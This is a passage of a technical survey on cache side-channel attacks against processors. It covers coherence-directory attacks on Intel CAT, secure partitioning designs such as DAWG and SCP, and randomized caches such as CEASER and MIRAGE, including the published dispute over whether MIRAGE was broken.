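The processors in these three studies had an inclusive LLC, which holds a copy of everything in the cores' private caches. The attack on GnuPG depended on this. Intel switched to a non-inclusive LLC with its Skylake servers. In this design, data from main memory goes directly into a core's private caches and usually reaches the LLC only when the core's L2 cache evicts it. An observer that fills the LLC no longer forces the victim's lines out of the victim's private caches, so it seemed that conflict attacks between cores might stop working.

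The processor still has to keep the cores' copies of data consistent. When one core writes to a line, the hardware must find and invalidate any copies that other cores hold. It finds them using a coherence directory, which records the cores that have each line. The directory needs an entry for every line in any private cache. If it runs out of space and drops an entry, the hardware must also remove that line from the private caches, because it could no longer track those copies.

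In this way, the directory brought back the weakness of an inclusive cache. Yan, Sprabery and colleagues (2019) showed in *Attack Directories, Not Caches* that an observer on one core can fill a directory set with entries for its own lines, forcing a victim's line out of another core's private cache. When the victim next uses the line, the directory needs a new entry for it, which displaces one of the observer's entries and the line it tracks. The observer detects the loss as a slow read. The researchers used the attack to recover key bits from RSA operations in GnuPG on a Skylake-X processor, without sharing memory or a core with the victim.

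The directory has too few ways for the caches it tracks. On the processor that Yan and colleagues studied, each directory set has 12 ways for lines in private caches, while a single core's L2 cache has 16. About 12 reads were enough to push a victim's line from its private cache into the LLC, and about 21 pushed it out to main memory.

CAT's masks apply to the LLC ways that hold data, not to these directory entries. When a tenant loads a line into its private cache, the line needs a directory entry whatever the tenant's mask, and that entry can displace another tenant's.

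### Testing CAT against a directory attack

Experts still disagreed about whether CAT was a useful defense. Some papers cited CATalyst as protection against cache attacks, while others dismissed CAT because of the directory attack, which nobody had tried with CAT switched on. Wieczorkiewicz, Branco and Lee ran that test in *On the Effectiveness of Intel's CAT as a Side-Channel Mitigation Technology* (2024).

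The test server had a 24-core Xeon Platinum 8175M, a Skylake processor with an 11-way LLC, and ran two VMs on the Xen hypervisor. The VMs shared no memory and ran on different cores. The hypervisor gave the receiving VM seven ways of the LLC and the sending VM the other four.

The attack failed at first because the software that searched for eviction sets assumed an LLC with 11 ways, and each VM could now fill only some of them. After the researchers entered the correct numbers, the search worked, although it took 10% to 20% longer. CAT also helped the two VMs slightly by keeping each one's activity from disturbing the other's measurements, so they could search at the same time.

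The resulting covert channel was as fast and as reliable as it had been without CAT. It carried 30 kilobits per second with a bit error rate of 4%. At 60 kilobits per second, the error rate rose to 40%.

The experiment shows that separate CAT partitions do not isolate two VMs on this processor. It does not show how easily an observer could steal a secret, because both VMs cooperated and ran a minimal test system instead of ordinary cloud software. But Yan and colleagues had already recovered key bits through the directory without CAT, and CAT made no significant difference to the channel in this experiment, so there is little reason to expect it to protect a victim.

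Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues did not test CATalyst. Its designers built it for an inclusive cache, where the protected lines stay in the LLC while a core uses them. On a non-inclusive processor, a core that loads a protected line would need a directory entry for it, which another tenant could probably displace. Sprabery and colleagues' system would have a similar problem because its isolated and ordinary regions run at the same time and would share the directory.

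Intel confirmed to Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues that it does not intend CAT as a defense against LLC side channels. Yan and colleagues had suggested giving the directory more ways, which would take a lot of chip area, or dividing it between cores much as CAT divides the cache. Existing processors offer neither option, though in *SecDir*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2019) simulated a redesigned directory with negligible performance overhead.

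### AMD and Arm

AMD calls its equivalent of Intel's resource controls Platform Quality of Service. Linux manages both companies' features through one interface, which covers cache space and memory bandwidth, according to the kernel documentation's *User Interface for Resource Control feature (resctrl)* (2016). Both companies present the features as a way to manage performance, AMD in the name it chose and Intel in its list of uses.

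Arm's version is Memory System Resource Partitioning and Monitoring (MPAM). Software assigns each program or VM a partition number, which accompanies its memory requests. Caches and memory controllers that support MPAM can then limit the space or bandwidth each partition can use. MPAM is optional, and the chip's designer decides which of these controls to include. Arm, too, presents it as a way to limit how much one program can affect another's performance.

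A quality-of-service feature can work well even if tenants share a directory, because occasional evictions barely affect average speed. But those evictions matter for security, and they also happen on Arm chips. *Attack Directories on ARM big.LITTLE Processors* describes a side channel through the snoop filter, a directory in Arm chips that combine fast cores with energy-efficient ones. A program can use the snoop filter to evict lines from another core's cache, even if the cores are in different clusters. A cache partition that left the snoop filter shared would not prevent this.

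## What must hardware change for cache partitions to be secure?

CAT controls where a tenant's new lines go, but the tenant can still hit on lines anywhere in the cache. A secure partition must isolate every lasting effect of a tenant's accesses that a neighbor could detect, which requires new hardware. *DAWG* (Kiriansky, Lebedev and colleagues, 2018) presents the usual reference design, Dynamically Allocated Way Guard.

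DAWG divides a cache by its ways, as CAT does, but gives each security domain two masks. One lists the ways where the domain may place lines, and the other lists the ways where it may find them. In the 16-way cache from the previous section, the observer has ways 0 to 7, the victim has ways 8 to 15, and both use a library that contains line 46. The victim's copy is in way 12. When the observer reads line 46, DAWG ignores the match in way 12, treats the read as a miss and fetches a second copy from memory into the observer's ways. The read is slow whether or not the victim has used the line, so Flush+Reload fails. The observer's flush instructions also affect only its own ways. Tenants can therefore keep sharing read-only libraries in main memory, but the cache may hold a copy for each domain.

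The extra hardware is small: 24 bits per logical processor, up to 256 bits of masks per cache, and one more logic gate on the path that detects cache hits.

### How replacement bits leak

Separating hits and misses is not enough, because each set also has a few bits that the cache uses to choose which line to replace. Many caches arrange these bits as a tree. In a set with four ways, the top bit points to the pair of ways that has gone unused longer, either 0 and 1 or 2 and 3. A lower bit for each pair points to one way within it. Every access sets the bits along its path to point away from the way it used.

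Suppose the observer has ways 0 to 2 of the small four-way cache and the victim has way 3. In set 2, the observer's lines are 102, 106 and 110, in that order. The observer reads 102 and then 106, which leaves the top bit pointing to ways 2 and 3. After a pause, it reads a new line, 114, which must replace one of its own three. Finally, it times a read of 102:

| During the pause | Top bit then points to | Line 114 replaces | Timed read of 102 |
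|---|---|---|---|
| Victim does not use set 2 | Ways 2 and 3 | 110, in way 2 | Fast |
| Victim reads line 46 | Ways 0 and 1 | 102, in way 0 | Slow |

The observer learns whether the victim used the set, even though the victim never displaces any of the observer's lines. Kiriansky and colleagues point out that CAT has this weakness because its classes share the replacement bits.

In DAWG, a tenant's accesses can change only the replacement bits for its own ways. If each tenant has two of the four ways, each has one of the lower bits to itself. Neither can change the top bit, and the cache substitutes a fixed value that leads to the tenant's own pair. The division into three ways and one would work poorly with this tree, because the fixed value would always send the observer's replacements to ways 0 and 1, and way 2 would keep the same line. Other replacement policies, including the one in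 the LLC that Kiriansky and colleagues simulated, keep a separate bit for each way, which makes any division easy.

### What DAWG costs and what it cannot stop

An operating system can put its kernel in a different domain from the programs it serves, but the kernel and programs still have to exchange data. DAWG lets each processor use separate domain numbers for fetching instructions, reading and writing. While the kernel copies a program's data, it reads from the program's ways and writes to its own ways. Linux already marks the seven simple routines that do this copying, so the kernel needs only small changes.

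No cache partition can stop a victim from revealing its own cache state through its response times. Suppose a program asks the kernel to do something that loads one of several table entries, depending on a secret. The program then makes a second request that reads an entry it chooses. If the second request finishes quickly, the two entries were probably the same, so the program learns about the secret even though all the cached data stayed in the kernel's partition. To prevent this, the kernel would have to make every request take the worst-case time or erase its cache state between requests.

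Kiriansky and colleagues measured DAWG's performance mainly in zsim, a processor simulator, with eight cores and a 16-way LLC. With half the LLC, the PARSEC benchmarks they tested slowed by at most 2%, but two graph-processing programs slowed by up to 15%. With only two LLC ways and two of the L2 cache's eight, most of the PARSEC programs slowed by 4% to 7%, and the worst by 12%. To estimate how duplicate copies of data affect performance, they ran pairs of graph programs on a real Haswell processor. For most graph sizes, the programs performed about as well with separate copies of their read-only data as with a shared copy.

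### More partitions than ways

A 16-way cache supports at most 16 DAWG domains at once, and a 64-core server could easily have more than 16 tenants running at once. The operating system can make additional domains take turns, but it must flush the ways before reassigning them. Even with 16 domains, each would have only one way, so each line could go in only one place, and lines that mapped to the same place would keep evicting each other.

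*Bespoke Cache Enclaves*, by Saileshwar and colleagues, divides the cache by sets, as page coloring does, but does not tie a tenant's cache allocation to its memory allocation. The hardware groups the sets of a 32 MB LLC into 512 clusters, each with 64 sets and 64 KB of capacity. A tenant can have any number of clusters, anywhere in the cache.

Say a tenant has three clusters, at positions 7, 200 and 41. When it reads a line, a hash of the address picks the first, second or third cluster in its list. If the hash picks the second, a table gives the position as 200, and the lowest six bits of the line's address pick one of the 64 sets there. Every address therefore maps to one of the tenant's own clusters. The lookup must always take the same time, because all tenants use the same tables and a variable delay would create a new side channel.

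The hash also has to spread lines evenly over any number of clusters. With three clusters, the simplest fast method would send half of a tenant's lines to one cluster and a quarter to each of the others. Saileshwar and colleagues combined five hash functions, which kept the busiest cluster within 0.3% of the average load.

In a simulation of 16 cores running 56 workloads, each core had an equal share of the LLC. Compared with an undivided cache, the average slowdown was 1.3% for the new design, 0.4% for page coloring and 2.2% for DAWG. The new design was slower than page coloring because its lookup adds three clock cycles to every LLC access. DAWG was slowest partly because the test gave each core just one cache way. The new design also needs slightly under 2% more LLC storage.

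Fine partitions matter more when tenants need different amounts of cache. In one test, a weather and ocean simulation called roms ran alongside 15 copies of a graph program that hardly benefited from the LLC. Cutting each copy's share from 2 MB to 0.5 MB left 24.5 MB for roms. It ran up to 40% faster than under DAWG, while the graph programs' speed changed by less than 2%.

Both designs trust the operating system to assign the partitions. That is unacceptable for an enclave, a protected region of memory that even the operating system cannot read, such as those that Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create. A malicious operating system could put a spying program in the enclave's partition. Townley, Arıkan and colleagues, in *Composable Cachelets* (2022), had the hardware assign partitions instead. They divided the cache by both sets and ways into 32 KB cachelets, each covering 512 sets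 of a single way in the cache they simulated. The hardware keeps a list of free cachelets and removes one from the list before giving it to an enclave, so two enclaves can never hold the same one.

The operating system can still reclaim a cachelet, a piece of an enclave's cache partition, when no free ones remain. An attacker might use this to remove one cachelet at a time and see which loss slowed the enclave down. To prevent this, the hardware replaces the missing cachelet before the enclave resumes and erases the enclave's whole partition, so the delay does not depend on which cachelet the attacker took.

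In simulations, most cryptographic programs lost little speed with a 256 KB partition, although one lost around 10%. Larger programs from the SPEC suite lost 5.9% on average with 512 KB and 1.45% with 2 MB. The added hardware would enlarge the processor by an estimated 0.84%.

### Data that two domains both write

DAWG can keep two copies of a cache line, one for each domain, as long as neither domain writes to it. If both domains wrote to the line, each write would have to invalidate the other domain's copy, which would reveal the write to that domain. DAWG therefore relies on the operating system not to share writable pages between domains.

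Separate cloud customers seldom need to write to the same memory, but programs under one operating system often do, using shared variables called locks to take turns and shared queues to pass messages. For such programs, Ramkrishnan, McCamant and colleagues (2026) propose Secure and Coherent Partitioning (SCP) in *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data*. A cache stores a line's address in a tag and its contents in a data slot. SCP divides the tags between domains but keeps all the data slots in one pool.

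Suppose domain A has line 46 in the cache, with a tag that points to data slot 9. When domain B reads line 46, the cache finds no match among B's tags and checks the other domains' tags. It finds A's tag, gives B a tag that also points to slot 9, and raises the slot's count of users from one to two. It then delays its answer until a read from main memory would have finished, so B cannot tell that A had the line. If the cache later evicts A's tag, the count falls to one and B can still read the line. The cache has as many data slots as tags, so one domain cannot push out another's data by filling the cache.

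The remaining signal is the time a write takes, which is longer if another domain has read the line because the hardware must first deal with the other copy. SCP can hide the difference by sending every write to a shared page through to the LLC. By default, it switches a page to this slower method only after the page's leaks reach a threshold, which was 16 per millisecond in the tests. The operating system can also leave the signal in place on pages where it does no harm.

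Ramkrishnan and colleagues tested standard attacks in gem5, another processor simulator. The observer's average read times, in clock cycles, were:

| Cache | Prime+Probe, victim idle | Prime+Probe, victim active | Flush+Reload, victim idle | Flush+Reload, victim active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 4.0 | 52.4 | 200 | 119 |
| DAWG | 4.0 | 4.0 | 200 | 200 |
| SCP | 4.0 | 4.0 | 200 | 200 |

The spread of the timings also did not depend on the victim under either design. On a line that both domains could write, the observer saw a gap of about 49 cycles when SCP left the signal in place and none when SCP sent every write to the LLC. The evidence for this last defense is weaker because, in the simulator version with a coherence directory, the researchers measured only changes in line state and left direct timing measurements for later.

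SCP needs 2.8% more LLC storage than an ordinary cache, and its speed was within 0.3% of DAWG's on the SPEC benchmarks. With either design, programs running alone with eight ways instead of 16 were about 20% slower than with an undivided cache. When eight or 16 programs ran together, which is closer to a busy server, they ran between about 2% slower and 4% faster with SCP. Sending writes to the LLC slows programs that constantly write to shared data, and two tests designed to do this ran 12% and 23% slower.

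### Partitions that change size

A fixed partition wastes cache whenever its tenant has little to do, so a provider would like to resize partitions as demand changes. But resizing can leak secrets. If a program goes through a 4 MB array only when a secret bit is 1, and the system responds by enlarging the program's partition, a neighbor whose own partition shrinks learns the bit.

Townley and colleagues had to exclude from their security proof any enclave that requests more cache in only one branch of a secret decision, because such a request can leak one bit. They suggest that the compiler put the request in both branches or in neither. The earlier *SecDCP* (Wang, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2016) lets only non-sensitive programs influence partition sizes, which does not help tenants of equal standing who all have secrets.

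*Untangle* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2023) allows some leakage and tries to bound it. The simplest bound assumes that the system reviews partition sizes at fixed times and is equally likely to choose any allowed size. With *n* sizes, each review then reveals log₂ *n* bits. Two sizes give 1 bit per review, so 1,000 reviews in a second could reveal 1,000 bits. Nine sizes give about 3.2 bits per review.

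This usually overstates the leak, because a real program produces only a few of the possible sequences. If the system also varies when it resizes, an exact count has to include both the choices and their timing. The total is the entropy of the choices plus the average entropy of the timing once the choices are known. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: two equally likely outcomes have 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. Zhao and colleagues give an example with two reviews and three possible histories:

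| Choices | Times of the two reviews | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Grow, keep | 100 and 200 cycles | 1/4 |
| Grow, keep | 150 and 300 cycles | 1/4 |
| Keep, keep | 120 and 240 cycles | 1/2 |

The two sequences of choices are equally likely, so seeing which one occurred reveals 1 bit. If it was "grow, keep", the timing reveals another bit; otherwise it adds nothing. The average for timing is half a bit:

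1 + (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.5 bits, or 0.75 bits per review

Untangle removes the first term by making the choices independent of secrets. Someone must first mark the instructions that depend on secrets, by hand or with analysis software. The system ignores these instructions when it estimates how much cache a program needs. It also reviews the size after a set number of unmarked instructions instead of a set time, because a secret can affect how many instructions the program runs in that time. The same public input then always produces the same sequence of sizes.

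Only the timing of resizes can now leak, and Untangle bounds this leakage by modeling a victim that deliberately uses the timing to send a message. A sender that waits 1, 2, 3 or 4 milliseconds between resizes can send 2 bits in an average of 2.5 milliseconds, or 800 bits per second. With waits of 1 to 8 milliseconds, it sends 3 bits each time, but the average wait rises to 4.5 milliseconds and the rate falls to 667 bits per second. This trade-off sets a maximum rate, which a victim that leaks unintentionally cannot exceed. Untangle lowers the maximum by requiring a minimum time between reviews and adding a random delay before each resize. It also counts less leakage when the size stays the same for several reviews, because a neighbor sees no change.

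Zhao and colleagues simulated eight cores sharing a 16 MB LLC, with nine possible partition sizes. In the four sets of programs they report in detail, Untangle leaked at most 0.7 bits per review on average, 78% less than the 3.2 bits leaked by the conventional method. Programs ran 11% to 14% faster with either method than with fixed partitions.

The average total for each program in these sets was between 39 and 96 bits. These are upper bounds, and most of the bits may be unrelated to a key. But the number of conventional reviews implies that the runs lasted only 0.2 to 0.34 seconds, so at this rate the bound would pass 128 bits, the length of a common AES key, in under a second. Untangle therefore needs a leakage budget. Once a program has used up its budget, its partition size stays fixed, even if the attacker runs the program again.

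For example, a leakage budget of 64 bits allows 20 reviews with the conventional method and about 91 with Untangle. But an active attacker can compete for cache so aggressively that the victim's partition changes size at every review. Untangle's leakage then rises to 3.8 bits per review, more than the conventional method's, and the budget runs out after 16 reviews. The attacker still learns no more than the budget allows, but the victim sooner loses the benefit of resizing.

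### Evidence and adoption

The case for each design depends on a particular attacker and, for the most part, on simulated hardware:

| Design | Attacker | Evidence for security |
|---|---|---|
| DAWG | A program without special privileges | Reasoning from the design; later, simulated attacks |
| Bespoke Cache Enclaves | A program on another core | Reasoning from the design |
| Composable Cachelets | A malicious operating system or another enclave | Proof about a formal model |
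| SCP | A program on the same core or another one | Simulated attacks |
| Untangle | A neighbor that sees every resize and its exact time | Mathematical bound, with leakage calculated in simulation |

The proof for Composable Cachelets is the strongest of these arguments within its limits. It shows that if two runs differ only in an enclave's secret, another program gets the same cache hits and misses in both, whatever that program does, as long as no partition changes size. But the proof's model has no clock, so it cannot represent delays caused by two requests competing for the same path.

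Simulated attacks are similarly limited, because they can reveal leaks only through the parts of the processor that the simulator includes. CAT failed on a real Skylake server because of the coherence directory. Kiriansky and colleagues noted that DAWG would also have to divide the directory of a non-inclusive cache, but they simulated only inclusive caches. Saileshwar and colleagues simulated a non-inclusive LLC but did not describe how to divide its directory.

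None of the five papers reports a commercial processor that uses its design. Ramkrishnan and colleagues say the problem of shared writable data has blocked widespread deployment of strict partitioning under a shared operating system for a decade. Chip makers would also have to accept that a program slows down when it needs more cache than its partition provides. Kiriansky and colleagues suggest estimating this slowdown on existing processors with CAT, since DAWG performs almost identically to CAT when tenants share no data.

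## Can scrambling cache addresses replace partitioning?

A randomized cache lets every tenant use the whole cache but chooses each line's set with a secret function of the address, so an observer cannot tell which of its own lines compete with the victim's. This avoids the main drawbacks of partitions. The number of tenants has no fixed limit, an idle tenant wastes no space, and the operating system has no partitions to assign. Designers have improved these caches in response to a long series of attacks, and the best designs appear to stop conflict attacks. But unlike a partition, none of them fully hides how much of the cache a victim is using.

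### Encrypting the address

Early randomized caches used a table to record the random location of every line. This works for a small L1 cache, but an 8 MB LLC would need a table of more than 1 MB. In *CEASER*, Qureshi (2018) proposed computing the location instead. A small cipher inside the LLC encrypts each 40-bit line address into another 40-bit number in about two clock cycles, and the cache uses the result to choose the set. Only the LLC uses the encrypted addresses, so the rest of the computer needs no changes.

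In the small cache from the first section, with 4 sets and 4 ways, the victim's line 46 shared set 2 with the observer's lines 102, 106, 110 and 114. If the cipher turns 46 into 7,301, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, line 46 goes into set 1 instead. The cipher probably scatters the observer's four lines over several sets too, so they no longer form an eviction set for line 46.

The observer can still find an eviction set by trial and error. If it reads a large group of its own lines and then finds that one has gone missing, some set must have received more lines than it has ways. In an 8 MB cache with 16 ways and 131,072 lines, a group of about 55,000 random lines is enough to cause this. The observer then has to work out which 17 of the 55,000 share the overfull set. The best method known in 2018 was to leave out one line at a time and read the rest again to see whether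 the conflict remained. That takes roughly as many reads as the square of the group's size:

55,000² ≈ 3 billion reads

Qureshi estimated that this would take 22 seconds. If the key changed only when the machine restarted, the observer could keep using the result until then.

CEASER therefore keeps changing the key. After every 1,600 accesses, it takes the 16 lines of one set and moves them to the places that the next key gives them. A pointer records how far this has gone. To find a line, the cache encrypts its address with the current key, and if that leads to a set it has already dealt with, it uses the next key instead. On average, CEASER moves one line per 100 accesses, so it replaces the whole mapping in:

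100 × 131,072 ≈ 13.1 million accesses

The search needs over 200 times as many, so the lines move before it can finish.

An observer could search a smaller group of lines, which is quicker but less likely to work. Large caches are often divided into banks, so it might target a single 1 MB bank with 1,024 sets. The bank's remapping period is 1.64 million accesses, which leaves time to search 1,280 lines. These average only 1.25 per set, and the observer needs 17 in the same set, so each group has less than a one in 20 billion chance of working. With more conservative assumptions about how many reads the observer needs, Qureshi calculated that an attack would take over 100 years to succeed. CEASER slowed 134 simulated workloads by an average of 1.1% and needed less than 24 bytes of extra storage.

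### Faster searches

This argument depends on how fast the best known search is. The following year, *New Attacks and Defense for Encrypted-Address Cache* (Qureshi, 2019) presented much faster searches that broke Qureshi's own design.

For a 16-way cache, the improved general search splits the observer's lines into 17 groups and leaves out one group at a time. If the conflict remains, the observer can discard that group. About 37% of groups contain none of the conflicting lines, so each round leaves about 63% of the lines. Over all rounds, the search takes about 37 reads for each line the observer started with.

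The observer can do better still if it knows how the cache chooses which line to replace. Many caches evict the line that has gone unused the longest. If a program cycles through 17 lines in a set with 16 ways, then once the set is full, each new line evicts the one the program will read next. When the observer reads its whole group a second time in the same order, every line in the overfull set misses, and all the others hit. The lines that miss form the eviction set, so the observer doesn't need to search for it.

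With 55,000 lines in the 8 MB cache, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Reads needed | Finishes within 13.1 million accesses? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one line at a time | 3 billion | No |
| Leave out groups of lines | 2 million | Yes |
| Exploit the replacement order | 110,000 | Yes |

To withstand the group search, CEASER would have to move 35 lines per 100 accesses instead of one. Qureshi found that this slowed programs by 6% on average and almost doubled the cache's active power. Withstanding the attack on the replacement order would take more than six moves per access, which is impractical. Replacing lines at random helps, but an observer could still find an eviction set in about 4.2 million accesses, well within the default period.

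Qureshi could not prove that the group search was the fastest possible. He posted a disguised version of the problem on a website for mathematical puzzles, and the best answers were about as efficient as his own. This is weak support for a security claim, because a faster search may still exist that nobody who tried the puzzle found.

CEASER's cipher had a separate flaw. Every stage only rearranges bits and XORs them with each other and the key. As a result, the difference between two encrypted addresses depends on the original addresses but not on the key. Two lines that share a set under one key therefore share a set under every key, so an eviction set remains useful after remapping. The paper *Brutus* refuted CEASER's security claims. Later designs generally use stronger ciphers, such as PRINCE and QARMA.

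### Two places for every line

Qureshi's 2019 paper also proposed a successor, CEASER-S, which splits a 16-way cache into two halves of eight ways and encrypts addresses with a different key for each half. In this design, called a skewed cache, a line has one possible set in each half, and the cache picks a half at random whenever it brings the line in.

An observer that wants to be sure of evicting a victim's line now needs lines that share its set in both halves. In a 1 MB bank, a random line shares the victim's set in one particular half with a probability of 1 in 1,024. For both halves, the probability is:

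1/1,024 × 1/1,024 ≈ 1 in a million

In one remapping period of 1.64 million accesses, the observer can try 1.64 million lines, but only one or two would conflict in both halves, and it needs 16. Qureshi calculated that even if the observer could recognize such lines instantly, it would succeed once in 18 years of continuous attack, and the eviction set would then work for about a millisecond. CEASER-S still moved only one line per 100 accesses, and the slowdown stayed at about 1%.

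ScatterCache, another 2019 design, takes the idea further by giving each line a different set in each cache way. It can also use the security domain's number to calculate these sets, so two domains that use the same library normally have their own copies of a line in different places. This protects against Flush+Reload.

Qureshi's calculation assumed that only lines that conflict in both halves are useful. But a conflict in a skewed cache is a matter of probability, and an observer can also work with lines that conflict in one half. Suppose the victim's line is in the left half, and the observer has a line that shares its set there. When the observer reads its line, the cache places it in the left half with a probability of 1/2. It then replaces the victim's line with a probability of 1/8, because the set has eight ways and the replacement is random. One read therefore evicts the victim's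 line with a probability of only 1/16. With 32 such lines, the probability that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (15/16)³² ≈ 87%

The observer doesn't know which half the victim's line is in, so it needs 32 lines for each half, or 64 in all. That is more than the 16 lines of an ordinary eviction set, but about one line in 500 qualifies instead of one in a million. In a 16-way ScatterCache, the observer likewise needs 32 lines for each of the 16 ways, or 512 in all. The attack becomes slower and less reliable but remains possible.

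Researchers found working methods to exploit this weakness. *MIRAGE* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2020) cites an attack that finds a partial eviction set for ScatterCache in 140,000 accesses. By comparison, CEASER-S allows 1.64 million accesses between remappings in a 1 MB bank. In 2021, Purnal and colleagues used probabilistic eviction sets in a simulated attack on AES encryption. That same year, Song and colleagues showed that an observer could find a usable eviction set within CEASER-S's remapping period.

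Song and colleagues thought the flaws were fixable and proposed changes to strengthen caches with a conventional set structure, but Saileshwar and Qureshi thought the sets themselves were the problem. In all of these designs, a new line can replace only one of a few tens of others, so every eviction tells the observer a little about the address that caused it. A better search algorithm can always make better use of that information.

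### How MIRAGE removes conflicts

In a fully associative cache, a new line can replace any line, so an eviction reveals nothing about the new line's address. However, the hardware would have to search tens of thousands of places at every access. MIRAGE gets nearly the same protection while searching only 28 places.

MIRAGE separates a line's tag, which holds its address, from the slot that holds its data. Tags are grouped into sets so the hardware can find them quickly, but each tag points to a data slot that can be anywhere in the cache. In a 16 MB cache, MIRAGE has 262,144 data slots and 458,752 tags, or 75% more tags than slots. The tags are split into two halves, and a cipher with a different key for each half chooses one set in each half for each line. On average, a set has 8 tags in use and 6 spare.

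When a program reads a line that isn't in the cache, MIRAGE takes these steps:

1. It encrypts the address to find the line's two possible tag sets.
2. It puts the tag in whichever set has more spare tags, or picks one at random if they are equal.
3. It chooses one data slot at random from the whole cache and removes the line stored there. A pointer from the slot leads back to that line's tag, which becomes spare.
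4. It puts the new line's data in the slot.

In the 16-line cache rebuilt this way, suppose the victim reads line 46, whose two possible tag sets have one and three spare tags. The cache uses the set with three, then picks data slot 11 at random, which holds the observer's line 109. The observer later finds line 109 missing, but the cache would have been just as likely to choose that slot if the victim had read line 42 or any other line, so no group of the observer's lines forms an eviction set.

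MIRAGE fails only if both possible tag sets are full. The cache would then have to remove a tag from one of them, as an ordinary cache does, and the observer would learn something about the address.

Choosing the emptier set makes an enormous difference. If MIRAGE picked one of the two sets at random, then even with six spare tags per set it would run into a full one about once in 2,600 new lines. But when it always picks the emptier set, a set can gain a fourteenth line only if both possible sets already have at least 13. If a fraction *p* of sets have 13 lines, the chance of picking two of them is about *p*². Saileshwar and Qureshi combined this with the rate at which random evictions remove lines. For nearly full sets, the probability P(*n*) that a set holds *n* lines is approximately:

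P(*n* + 1) = 8/(*n* + 1) × P(*n*)²

The 8 is the average number of lines in a set. Since each step squares the previous probability, the values shrink extremely fast. The chance that a set has 13 lines is about 10⁻⁹, and the chance that it has 14, and is full, is about 10⁻¹⁷. A new line causes a conflict only if both of its sets are full:

10⁻¹⁷ × 10⁻¹⁷ = 10⁻³⁴

At one new line per nanosecond, this would happen about once in 10¹⁷ years. With fewer spare tags, it would happen much sooner:

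| Spare tags per set | New lines per conflict | Time per conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | 8 microseconds |
| 4 | 200 million | 0.16 seconds |
| 5 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 6 | 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ years |

Saileshwar and Qureshi checked the formula by simulating 10 trillion new lines. The results matched the formula for up to four spare tags. With five or six, the simulation produced no conflicts, as the formula predicts, so the last two rows of the table come from the formula alone.

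The argument for MIRAGE is better than the one for CEASER because it counts even a single conflict as a failure, so it does not depend on how cleverly an observer searches. It still assumes that the keys remain secret and that the cipher spreads addresses evenly over the sets. Conflicts are so rare that an observer has nothing to learn from, so MIRAGE does not need to change its keys regularly. A few conflicts would be a sign that someone had discovered the mapping, and the cache could respond by changing the keys and emptying itself.

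MIRAGE also protects against Flush+Reload on read-only memory. Each tag includes an 8-bit security domain ID, and a program can hit only on lines from its own domain, so up to 256 domains can have separate copies of the same line. Like DAWG, it does not protect memory that two domains can both write to.

MIRAGE's extra tags and pointers take 20% more storage than an ordinary LLC. A version with 50% more tags instead of 75% needs 17% more storage. To avoid conflicts, this version moves an existing tag to its alternative set when both sets are full, and with up to three attempts it would have a conflict about once in 22,000 years. In simulations of 58 workloads, MIRAGE was 2% slower on average than an ordinary cache, partly because every access took four more clock cycles. The most affected workloads ran 6% to 7% slower. The LLC's estimated power consumption rose by 21%, or about 4 watts.

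### The dispute over whether MIRAGE was broken

Chakraborty, Bhattacharya, Saha and Mukhopadhyay claimed in *Are Randomized Caches Truly Random?* (2023) that they could cause conflicts in MIRAGE. *The Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2023) found several errors in their code.

The simulation left out the random eviction that accompanies every new line, so it kept adding lines without removing any. By the time a conflict occurred, it had put 395,470 lines into a cache with room for 262,144. A second simulation initially marked each tag as used with a probability of one half, which left some sets full before the attack began. The cipher also gave wrong outputs for its own published test cases and spread addresses unevenly. Across a million addresses, the number per set had a standard deviation of 31, compared with 7.9 for a correct cipher, as expected from random placement.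 After Saileshwar and Qureshi corrected these errors, the conflicts disappeared.

The critics then shifted their emphasis from conflicts to occupancy. *A short note on the paper 'Are Randomized Caches Really Random?'* (2023) reports an occupancy attack on a simulated MIRAGE and concludes that a defense against one class of attack can make a cache more vulnerable to another. In their larger evaluation of randomized caches, the same four researchers and Mishra described conflicts in MIRAGE as practically negligible, which settled the argument about conflicts in MIRAGE's favor.

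### What a full cache still reveals

Randomization hides which lines compete, but an observer can still count how many of its own lines have been evicted. Saileshwar and Qureshi acknowledged this when they introduced MIRAGE, writing that the only known effective remedy was to give each tenant a fixed share of the cache.

Chakraborty and colleagues asked whether randomization makes occupancy attacks easier. They simulated a 16 MB LLC to test CEASER, CEASER-S, ScatterCache and MIRAGE, along with SassCache, a later design that limits how much of the cache each security domain can reach.

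In a covert-channel test, the receiver filled part of the cache with its own lines, and the sender then read 1,000 lines to signal a 0 or 2,000 to signal a 1. With MIRAGE, the receiver needed about 10,000 lines to tell the two signals apart. It counted an average of 490 misses for a 0 and 540 for a 1, most of them caused by its own lines evicting each other. It needed at least 30,000 lines with an ordinary cache and about 40,000 with CEASER-S and ScatterCache.

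MIRAGE did worst because each new line immediately evicts a random one, while the other designs evict nothing until a set is full. This gap is partly due to the test, in which the other caches were mostly empty, so most new lines went into unused places. An LLC on a busy server is usually full, so a new line has to replace an existing one in any of these designs.

In their second test, the researchers filled the cache beforehand, and an observer tried to identify which SPEC benchmark its neighbor was running. The observer occupied 15% of the LLC and made 500 guesses for each design. It succeeded most often with MIRAGE and less often with ScatterCache, and only SassCache left it with no significant advantage. The test somewhat favored the attacker because the observer got its miss count directly from the simulator, whereas a real tenant would have to infer it from noisy timings. The simulation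 also made the neighbor wait until the observer was ready.

The most serious claim was the recovery of a full AES key from MIRAGE. Cao and Saileshwar traced this result to the simulation, which repeated the same sequence of "random" evictions. They also found that the analysis had used about six times as many recordings as it reported, so even with the repeated sequence, the key began to leak after 1,400 encryptions rather than 300.

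In *Addendum*, Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025) replied that their result was reproducible with the MIRAGE code available at the time, and that the corrected version still leaks. When they ran the corrected version with two AES keys and the same message, the observer's timings differed between the keys. If the timing distributions were identical, the probability of such a gap would be about 10⁻¹². They did not recover a key and left that for later work.

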